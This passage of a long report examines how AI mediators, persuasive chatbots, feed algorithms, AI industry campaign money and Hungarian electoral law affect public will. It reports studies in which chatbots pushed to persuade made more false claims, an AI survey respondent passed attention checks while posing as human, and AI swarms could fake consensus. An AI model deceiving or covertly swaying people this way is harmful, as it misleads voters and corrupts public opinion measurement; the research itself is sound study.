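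These replies work as a defence of how one could use the machine, but the data don't fully support them as a description of the experiments. The training rewarded endorsement, and the main measures were endorsement and changes of position. Participants said they had moved closer to the group in 30% of rounds and had not changed their view in 60%. Nobody measured whether the changes lasted beyond the session, or whether participants could state their opponents' reasons better afterwards. An obvious next test would be to give people Flechtner's index before and after a session. So far, the evidence suggests that the machine finds wording people accept and brings their positions slightly closer together, but we don't know whether they reason together along the way.

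People who accept such a system in an experiment may not accept it in politics, where something is at stake. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) reports a study of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI in general. The participants had not seen such a system at work, and experience might change their minds.

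### Who could tilt the result

Whoever sets the question can steer the discussion before it begins. "Should the National Health Service be privatised?" and "Should patients be free to choose a private clinic at public expense?" would lead to different opinions and so different common ground. In the British study, a language model generated 10,000 questions from 175 examples written by the researchers, who kept about 5,500 after removing those likely to provoke offensive comments. That is sensible in an experiment, but it means the results come from milder political conflicts. In Polis the organisers write the opening statements and can remove later ones.

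Control of the model gives an operator more opportunity to manipulate the result, and outsiders would find it harder to notice. Participants choose only among the drafts that reach them, so an operator who keeps a certain compromise out of the pool can get the result he wants even if he counts every vote honestly. Riker warned that politicians who control an agenda have the same advantage, but a parliamentary agenda is public. An operator could also manipulate the model that predicts participants' rankings. Even without manipulation, Tessler and colleagues warn, these predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or another language, so the system could misjudge which drafts those people prefer.

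Chooi and colleagues' tests show how much a model's common-ground statement can differ from what the people concerned see as common ground. They asked a general-purpose model to write such a statement on abortion, first for a politically mixed set of simulated voters and then for a set of conservatives. The figures are again the share of voters one would have to disregard.

| Source of the statement | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
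|---|---|---|
| Veto-based rule, choosing among voters' statements | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Model that knew only the topic | 0.010 | 0.278 |
| Model that also had 20 statements from the voters' side | 0.006 | 0.231 |
| Model that had the topic and descriptions of 20 voters | 0.003 | 0.107 |
| Statement chosen at random | 0.061 | 0.175 |

The model did worse than chance for the conservatives unless it had descriptions of the voters. The Habermas Machine has special training and a simulated election to correct its drafts, so it would probably do better. The failure still matters, because a government or company in a hurry is more likely to use an ordinary chatbot than a purpose-built mediator.

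The voting rule is the easiest part to check, since anyone with the rankings can repeat the count and see whether another rule would have produced a different winner. Checking becomes harder as more people take part. For 1,000 residents, the 2026 paper suggests 100 virtual tables of ten. Their statements go to ten clusters of ten tables each, and then to a final round among the clusters. If a simple majority decided each level, a bloc of only 216 people could carry the final round, provided they held six seats at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Blending opinions into one text would weaken this effect, and random seating would make such a pattern very unlikely, but the organisers would have to prove that the seating was random.

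As a safeguard, the 2026 paper proposes showing participants the rankings the model predicted for them, so that they can correct mistakes. Zaghouani would link each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it and test the link by removing a contribution and generating the text again. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresents them, and people would have to ratify the final version. Nobody has yet tried his scheme, and it would not catch manipulation by omission, since a clause the model never wrote has no links to inspect. To find what is missing, someone independent of the operator would need the original opinions and a different model to draft from them.

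## Political persuasion by chatbots and feeds: what the experiments found

A campaign, a government or the company that built a language model could instruct it to argue for one side, instead of looking for common ground as the Habermas Machine does. Social media owners have a different kind of influence, because they decide which posts people see first. Both shape opinions well before anyone votes. Large randomised experiments have found clear effects from both, but most of a chatbot's effect fades within months, and few people outside a paid study would give a chatbot as much attention as the participants did.

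### How far a conversation moves people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with one of 19 language models told to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The positions covered 707 issues, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

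The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, raised agreement by 11.8 points compared with a control group. Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, raised it by 9.1 points. These are average movements along the scale, so an effect of ten points doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides. When the team contacted participants in the first experiment again after a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

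Voters' opinions of presidential candidates moved less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues paired 2,306 Americans, by Gizmodo's count, with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), Vargiu and Nai put the effect of three rounds of messages at two to three points out of 100, with about a third of it remaining a month later. The chatbots moved a candidate's opponents more than the candidate's supporters. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, according to AEI, an American think tank.

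The same team found effects of ten points or more on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, probably because fewer people had firm views on it. They also ran experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that across this work and the British study, opposing voters often moved by ten points or more.

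In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as chatbots. They compared chatbots with several groups of human persuaders on ten British policy questions. The whole study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a chatbot. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

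| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They reached 9.7 points, which was still 4.1 behind the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

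The AI was also better than the canvassers at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for seven years. Canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

The team surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated their attitudes again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They also found no remaining effect on donations. Anyone who wants durable support from such conversations would probably have to repeat them.

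### More claims, more of them false

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its checkable claims per conversation also fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive.

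In the 2025 experiments, models told to supply facts and evidence moved people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Storytelling and moral appeals did less well. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear gain from tailored messages.

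They found no clear gain from interaction either, but Hackenburg and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message.

Making the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims in the 2025 study were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information in its arguments, its share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%. They also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who had disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

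The falsehoods were probably a by-product of pushing models to produce many claims, because a model seems to run out of true ones. When the team told one model to make up evidence, its accuracy fell but it persuaded no better. David Rand, who worked on both 2025 papers, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that lies are not "more compelling than truth". In the 2026 study, however, whether participants thought a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were false.

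How far this concentrates power depends on who can build a persuasive model. Larger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in computing power added only about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also improved Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, by having a second model score at least 12 possible replies at each turn and send the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign with modest resources could therefore run a persuasive model, though it would still need to get people to talk to it.

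### Control over what people see

A platform's owner may be able to shift users' political views just by changing the order of posts. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. The sample was 4,965 users, according to Nature Asia. Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. These figures are changes in the share of users, so they are not comparable with movements along a 100-point scale.

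Switching the algorithm off had little effect. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, demoted posts from traditional news media, and led users to follow conservative activists. Users kept following these activists after returning to the chronological feed, so they still saw their posts. This may explain why earlier experiments found no political effects from switching off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram for people who had long used it. Gauthier and colleagues detected no change in which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of them works, suggests that party identity may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. The data show what the algorithm did in 2023, but not whether anyone at X intended it.

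In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users for a week during the 2024 presidential campaign. The extension used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, then moved them up for some users and down for others. Users who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The experiment was too short to show how long these effects last. But the extension worked without X's cooperation, so outsiders can test the effects of a feed even if its owner objects.

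### From a paid survey to a campaign

Real campaigns have far smaller effects. Vargiu and Nai think political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American general elections, and their best estimate of the persuasive effect of campaign contact and advertising was zero.

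Attention explains part of the gap. Participants in the 2026 study spent a median of 14 minutes in conversation because the researchers paid them. A campaign has to get that time from people who are busy or bored by politics. If it persuaded one voter in fifty to finish such a conversation and moved each of them by ten points, average opinion across the electorate would move by 0.2 points. If 40% of the effect remained a month later, the shift would be 0.08 points. That could still decide a very close race, especially if the campaign chose its voters well. Hackenburg and colleagues note that some campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, but the experiments cannot show how many people will reply or keep replying.

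Each participant in the American election experiment heard from one chatbot, but a voter during a campaign hears from both sides and from relatives, news outlets and churches. If both campaigns have similar tools, much of their effect may cancel out. Voters can also discount a source they distrust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers asked ChatGPT to correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economics. ChatGPT persuaded people less when they had first read a warning that its training data favoured the other party.

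On this evidence, chatbots are a useful new tool for campaigns in competitive elections, but they don't give a campaign control over opinion. The risk of such control grows if one side has a better model or reaches many more people, and it grows most if its rivals cannot respond.

### What an elite would do with cheap persuasion

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show why an elite that could easily change public opinion might not want everyone to agree with it. In each period, the elite chooses between two policies and needs at least half the public to support its choice. If the public is evenly split, it can adopt either policy. The policy it prefers may change with circumstances. The elite can shift public support, but the resources this takes rise faster than the size of the shift. Support then stays where the elite left it.

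In an invented example, the elite gains 100 from getting its way. Moving public support by 10 points costs it 25, and moving support by 20 points costs 100. The elite and 60% of the public favour a policy, but there is an even chance that the elite will want the opposite next year. If it does nothing now, it may have to pay 25 next year to bring support down to 50%, an expected cost of 12.5. If it lowers support to about 57% now, it pays roughly 3 today and an expected 5.5 next year. This is cheaper, so the elite weakens a majority that currently agrees with it.

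An elite benefits from a divided public because it can then change the majority view with little persuasion whenever its own preferences change. Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves support away from an even split, however many periods the model runs. When persuasion costs less, the elite moves opinion toward an even split faster, and does so in more united societies. In Kunievsky's example, an elite facing 75% support does best to leave opinion alone, but if persuasion costs fall by three-quarters, it does best to lower support to about 67%.

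Competition can reverse this. Suppose two elites with opposite preferences take turns in power. Starting from 60%, the first can gain by raising support to 70%, because its rival would then have to spend 100 to win something worth 100. The move costs 25 and gives the first elite an even chance of keeping a policy worth 100, an expected gain of 50. Kunievsky calls such a position a "semi-lock". But if persuasion costs fall by three-quarters, only 90% support would deter the rival, and reaching it would cost 56, more than the expected gain. In his simulations of long rivalries, opinion again moves towards an even split once persuasion is cheap.

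The model has no data behind it and depends heavily on the assumption that opinions, once changed, stay changed. If nearly all of an AI's effect disappears within a year, the elite's advantage fades too, and it has to keep paying for persuasion. Polarisation here also means only an even division of opinion, without the hostility that Piccardi and colleagues measured. The argument's useful point is that majority rule alone does not protect a public will if the people who need the majority can also shape it. Close votes on every issue can look like healthy disagreement, and an observer would struggle to tell whether someone had arranged them.

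### Invented crowds and invented respondents

A small group can also fake public opinion without changing what people privately think. One person with language models can run thousands of accounts, each with its own biography, style and memory of past conversations. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* that such accounts could join online communities and create the appearance of a consensus. Their paper is a forecast and does not measure any effect on opinion.

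Kuran's example of ten potential protesters shows why a false crowd could matter even if it persuades nobody. In the original version, one person protests and the next two wait until 20% of the crowd has joined. Adding two fake protesters makes the crowd look like 12 people, three of them protesting (25%). The two who were waiting then join, others follow, and eventually nine of the ten real people protest. Fake loyalists can stop a protest from spreading. In the version where the second person joins at 10%, one protester among ten is enough to start the movement. With ten fake loyalists in the crowd, that protester is only 5% of it, and nobody else joins.

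Officials who ask for public comment face a similar problem. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that masses of AI-written submissions can distort what institutions take to be public demand. Checking that each sender is real would only partly help, because officials have often treated a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its author cared about the issue, and that sign becomes unreliable once anyone can produce such a letter in seconds.

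Opinion polls could correct a false impression, but they can be manipulated too. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) describes an AI survey respondent built by the political scientist Sean Westwood. It kept up a consistent persona, remembered its earlier answers and matched its writing to the persona's education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses would have been enough to change the leader in seven national polls before the 2024 election. So few were needed because the races were close. In a poll of 1,000 people split 51% to 49%, 21 extra answers for the second candidate would put her ahead.

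This also affects the persuasion research, because both British studies recruited their participants online. The 2026 team disabled copying and pasting, which stops a person from pasting in a chatbot's answer but doesn't stop a program that types its answers. Nobody has shown that such programs influenced the results. Pollsters and researchers can recruit from address lists or interview people face to face, but both methods cost far more.

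### If most people used one assistant

The limits on campaign persuasion would weaken if one group controlled the assistant that most people use. The group would already have people's attention, because they open the assistant for help with work, illness or homework. Rivals could not buy a place in the conversation. Because people return every day, the group could also renew an effect that would otherwise fade. A slight slant in the assistant's answers might then be enough to shift public opinion. If half of all adults used the assistant and it moved their views by one point, average opinion would shift by 0.5 points, compared with 0.2 points in the earlier example of a campaign that moved one voter in fifty by ten points.

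The group would not need to start political conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could decide which positions their models will argue for. If a model wrote excellent speeches for one side of a referendum and declined to help the other, the first side would have an advantage even if both had equal access to the model. A government that controls broadcasters, as Hungary's did after 2010, has a comparable advantage, but its critics can watch the same broadcasts and complain about them. Conversations with an assistant are private, and a slant that appears only for some users or on some topics would be hard to prove from outside.

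Users of a biased assistant could switch to a competitor, if there is one, and people who suspect a bias are harder to persuade. Both protections depend on someone discovering the bias and on users hearing about it from a source other than the assistant. The effect of months of daily use is still unknown, and Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research. The nearest evidence is the seven-week experiment on X, which changed people's views on current issues but not their party loyalties.

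## AI industry money in the 2026 US elections

The people who build and finance AI have also sought influence by paying for election campaigns. Two networks of political groups together spent at least $117 million on the US midterm elections of November 2026. One wanted light regulation, and its biggest named donors were technology investors and the president of OpenAI. The other wanted stricter rules, and half of its money came from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Polls that autumn found that most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. It is fairly easy to trace where the money went, but its effects are much harder to determine.

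### Two networks and their donors

Leading the Future is a super PAC that launched in August 2025. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, including company money, as long as it doesn't coordinate its spending with candidates. Leading the Future copied the method of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes that method as building a very large fund, punishing candidates who oppose the industry and rewarding allies in both parties. Leading the Future has one arm that supports Democrats, Think Big, and another that supports Republicans, American Mission. Its nonprofit arm can run issue advertisements without disclosing who paid for them.

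OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded a venture capital firm with large AI holdings, gave $12.5 million each. Together, the four gave about $50 million, nearly as much as the $54 million the network is known to have spent.

The network says it raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee reported $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign finance. The larger figure covers the whole network, so the two may be consistent, but outsiders can't fully check the difference from official filings because one arm keeps its donors secret.

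The rival network, Public First, supports more government oversight. Its group Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. HR NEWS notes that the network also has a transparency problem. The two networks disagreed most sharply over whether Congress should override state AI laws with a single national law, as Leading the Future wanted.

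NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Fairshake spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. The AI networks concentrated on primaries, the elections in which parties choose their candidates. The Intercept's analysis of official records, as summarised by HR NEWS, found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general-election races.

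Donors have good reason to prefer primaries. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigning did little to persuade voters in general elections but could persuade them in primaries, where they can't rely on party labels. Turnout is also lower in primaries, so each changed vote counts for more.

### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a state legislator and former computer engineer, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary effectively decides the seat. Bores was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires developers of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the time, to be more open about safety. He also proposed independent safety testing, a possible kill switch, and taxes on AI to compensate workers who lose their jobs. He was the only candidate Leading the Future opposed,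 according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

A week before the vote, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported more than $7 million in spending against Bores. Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million to help him, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million. By the end, AI groups had spent over $27 million on the race, including about $8 million from Leading the Future and $15 million from Public First.

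The attack advertisements criticised Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with military and immigration contracts, for accepting donations from its employees, and for having the support of rival AI groups. Leading the Future opposed him because of his AI legislation, but a voter who turned against him over Palantir was, if anything, expressing distrust of the technology industry. Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, donated to the network.

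Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39%, with most of the votes counted. Lasher had advantages besides Leading the Future's money. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, who had mentored him, and the state's governor both endorsed him. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, gave at least $10 million to support him. With Bloomberg's money added to Leading the Future's, outside spending came to roughly $18 million against Bores or for Lasher and $19 million for Bores.

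Each voter who switches candidates changes the gap by two votes, so a four-point gap closes if 2% of voters switch. The advertisements could plausibly have moved that many. But the larger sum spent for Bores presumably moved some voters the other way, and Transformer reports an argument that the attacks made him better known. Nobody can tell from the returns what would have happened without either campaign.

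The industry also did not clearly gain an ally. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" that had shown such interest in the race.

### What people said they wanted

Opinion polls should be better evidence than the Bores vote of how people wanted the government to handle AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls and includes the wording of their questions.

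| Poll in 2026 | Sample | Words used in the question or answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | "moving too quickly, too slowly, or at about the right pace" | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | "Stop", "slow down", "keep the current pace of" or "speed up" development | 55% stop or slow down |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | "stop" or "slow down" developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% stop or slow down |
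| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | "developing too fast, not developing fast enough", or at about the right pace | 64% too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | "advancing too quickly or too slowly" | 71% too quickly |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls took place about a week apart and offered the same four choices: stop, slow down, continue or speed up. In the CBS poll, 12% chose to stop and 37% supported the current pace, compared with 30% and 14% in the Quinnipiac poll. Quinnipiac's wording probably explains much of the difference. It described the stop as temporary and gave a reason for it, so continuing could sound like refusing a safety check. But the pollsters also recruit people differently, and the news changed between the polls. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster would have to assign the two versions at random within one survey.

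The British firm Public First polled more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. GZERO Media (2026) notes that the firm has no connection with Public First Action. The Greek newspaper To Pontiki reports in *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026) that respondents could say either that AI was already advanced enough and development should pause to reduce risks, or that development should continue to bring significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom, with France, Spain, Canada and the United States in between. Between 30% and 40% in each country wanted development to continue.

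The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) found that 48% of its American sample of 2,064 chose the pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% didn't know. Among those who gave an opinion, about 61% chose the pause. A year earlier, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* had found 67% of Americans in favour. Verasight told respondents that some experts had proposed a temporary pause, until stronger regulations were in place, on systems that outperform humans at most tasks. It did not mention any benefits that a pause might delay. Campaigners on either side could quote accurate figures from these polls and leave very different impressions.

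People are more sharply divided over foreign competition. In Politico's poll, 53% of people in both Canada and the United Kingdom would accept falling behind other countries for the sake of safety, while nearly half of those who had voted for Trump in 2024 said the United States should stay ahead even if that meant taking risks. But *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that when Fox News asked registered voters in December 2025 to choose between a careful approach that managed risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, eight in ten chose the careful approach. It is easy to agree with the word "careful", and Fox News didn't tell respondents that being careful might mean falling behind.

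Questions about feelings get more positive answers. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People can enjoy using a chatbot and still want its makers to slow down. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, interprets Politico's data differently. He points out that at least a third of respondents in every country but Spain had rarely or never used AI, and he expects their fear to fade with experience.

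In the five American polls, despite their different wording, only 1% to 8% of respondents thought AI was moving too slowly or wanted companies to speed up. In three of the four polls that reported results by party, a majority of Republicans said AI was moving too fast. The direction of opinion is clear, but a legislator could not tell from these polls whether people wanted a pause, stricter tests or just more care.

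Voters who wanted a slower pace also lacked an obvious party to vote for. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

### November

Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won seats in Congress, compared with ten of Public First's 17. But Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who were likely to win without its money, so its higher win rate doesn't show that it spent its money better. In May, for instance, it supported Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, both already favourites according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*.

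The network's riskier candidates mostly lost. Two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Laurie Buckhout won a crowded Republican primary in North Carolina with the network's help, then lost the general election.

*Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) interprets the results as a rejection of Silicon Valley's biggest donors. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat by appealing to voters who were uneasy about data centres. Two years earlier, Fairshake had spent more than $40 million to remove him from the Senate. But Democrats did well across the country, so some of the candidates who campaigned on AI would probably have won without mentioning it.

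Exit polls don't show clearly how much AI mattered to voters. According to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Shortly before the election, however, HR NEWS reported that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. Both can be true, because a voter can call many issues major factors but can rank only a few of them high.

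### Does policy follow the wealthy?

A single election is weak evidence of a general pattern, so political scientists have compared many policies at once. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page made the best-known case for unequal influence in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in national policy. For each change, they estimated support among people at the median income and among people at the 90th percentile. They also counted the powerful interest groups for and against it, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

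Considered alone, the views of middle-income people predicted policy quite well. But when a statistical model also included the views of the affluent and the positions of interest groups, the estimated effect of middle-income people's views was only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. On the same scale, the effect was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. A policy change happened about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did.

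Two replies, Omar Bashir's *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) and Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien's *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), point out that rich and middle-income people usually want the same thing. Majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the remaining 185, the rich got their way about 98 times (53%) and the middle-income group about 87 times (47%). Tossing a fair coin 185 times would often produce a gap that large.

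Bashir also ran the original method on simulated data in which middle-income people did have influence, and found that the method tended to miss much of that influence. The two groups' opinions are so similar that the data provide little information for separating their effects. Together, the three influences explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

Gilens and Page answered that people who get what they want because the affluent happen to agree with them have no influence of their own. The distinction is fair, and it matters for how secure a public will is, since the affluent may stop agreeing. Counting wins is also a blunt test because it treats 51% support like 90% support, and the two groups differed by only about 11 points on average in the disputed cases. Treated as a sample, the 185 disputes are compatible with the affluent winning 46% to 60% of such contests. The replies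 undermine the claim that ordinary Americans have no influence, but they can't rule out a moderate advantage for the rich.

Neither side measured what billionaires want. A household at the 90th percentile of income earned about $146,000 in 2012, so its opinions reveal little about Andreessen's. The measure of interest groups fits the AI industry better, but it subtracts the groups against a proposal from those in favour. Two networks that spend $117 million on opposite sides could therefore cancel out and appear to have no influence.

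In the study, even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time, because American institutions give opponents many chances to block a law. Congress's failure to slow AI down, when 77% of people polled wanted companies to stop or slow down, therefore does not by itself show that donors prevented it.

### Effects that no vote count records

Campaign money may influence politicians who never face an attack advertisement. Bores warned during his campaign that the spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter regulation, later accused Leading the Future of trying to intimidate them. This effect is hard to observe because a bill that is never drafted never comes to a vote. Researchers could look for it by comparing how many AI bills legislators sponsored before and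 after the Bores race, and by checking whether those facing difficult primaries became more cautious than colleagues in safe seats. The November results may have had the opposite effect, by showing politicians that they could win while criticising the industry.

Donations to likely winners may also make those winners more willing to listen to the donor. A candidate who would have won anyway may still remember that Leading the Future helped, though the filings can't show whether any officeholder changed a vote in return.

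Donors can also narrow the policy choices available to voters. NDTV Profit describes both networks as "unabashed promoters of AI". One offered candidates money to support light national rules, and the other to support stricter oversight. Neither sought a pause in AI development, although 48% of Americans in Politico's poll preferred one.

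## Hungary since 2010: elections held while the channels of public will narrowed

Fidesz, led by Viktor Orbán, governed Hungary from 2010 to 2026, and for most of that time it held the two-thirds of parliamentary seats needed to change the constitution. It could therefore rewrite the election rules alone, which neither of the two American AI networks could do. Fidesz held every election on schedule, but political scientists describe its rule as democratic backsliding, the step-by-step weakening of elections, courts, media or other checks by people who hold office. Backsliding happens through a long series of laws, many of which look too technical to fight over. Citizens therefore lack the obvious moment to resist that a sudden attempt to seize power gives them, as in South Korea in December 2024.

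### A constitution without the opposition

In April 2010 Fidesz and its small ally, the Christian Democrats, won 52.7% of the party-list vote. Hungary was in an economic crisis, and the governing Socialists had never recovered from a leaked recording in which their prime minister admitted to colleagues that they had lied to the public. The electoral system dated from the end of communist rule and favoured the largest party, so the two allies won 263 of 386 seats, or 68%.

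The two-thirds rule was supposed to make government and opposition agree on constitutional change, but it no longer restrained a side that held two-thirds by itself. *Disabling the Constitution* (2012), by Miklós Bánkuti, Gábor Halmai and Kim Lane Scheppele, describes how Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to repeal an older provision that required four-fifths of members to agree on how to draft a new constitution. Parliament passed the new constitution, called the Fundamental Law, in April 2011, about five weeks after receiving the text. No opposition party voted for it. Hungary never held a referendum on the document, although the Irish parliament needed one to remove even a single article.

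Fidesz also made much wider use of cardinal laws, which parliament can change only with a two-thirds majority. According to *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026), the constitution reserved about 35 areas for these laws, including family policy and taxation. A later government with 55% of the seats would therefore be unable to change much of what its voters had elected it to change. This would obstruct public will at the enforcement stage, and only after Fidesz had lost.

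### From votes to seats

A new electoral law in 2011 cut parliament to 199 members. Voters elect 106 of them in single-member constituencies, where the candidate with the most votes wins, and 93 from national party lists. The table gives the winner's official results and the number of seats it would have had if all seats had been allocated in proportion to list votes.

| Election | Winner | List votes | Seats | Share of seats | Seats in proportion to votes |
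|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 52.7% | 263 of 386 | 68.1% | 204 |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 44.9% | 133 of 199 | 66.8% | 89 |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54.1% | 135 of 199 | 67.8% | 108 |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53.2% | 141 of 199 | 70.9% | 106 |

Fidesz's vote share fell by nearly eight points in 2014, but it kept its two-thirds majority with no seat to spare. It won 96 of the 106 constituencies because opposition voters split between an alliance of left-wing parties and the far-right Jobbik. The old system had a second round, in which weaker candidates could withdraw in favour of a stronger one. The 2011 law abolished that round, so opposition parties had to agree on joint candidates before they knew who was strongest.

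The national lists were meant to compensate parties for votes that won no constituency seat, but the new law also compensated winners. Suppose three candidates get 18,000, 14,000 and 8,000 votes. The losers' votes all go to their parties' national lists. The winner needed only 14,001 votes to take the seat, so the other 3,999 go to the winning party's list. Scheppele calculated in *Legal but Not Fair* (2014) that this rule gave Fidesz six extra seats that year. Without them it would have had 127, too few to change the constitution.

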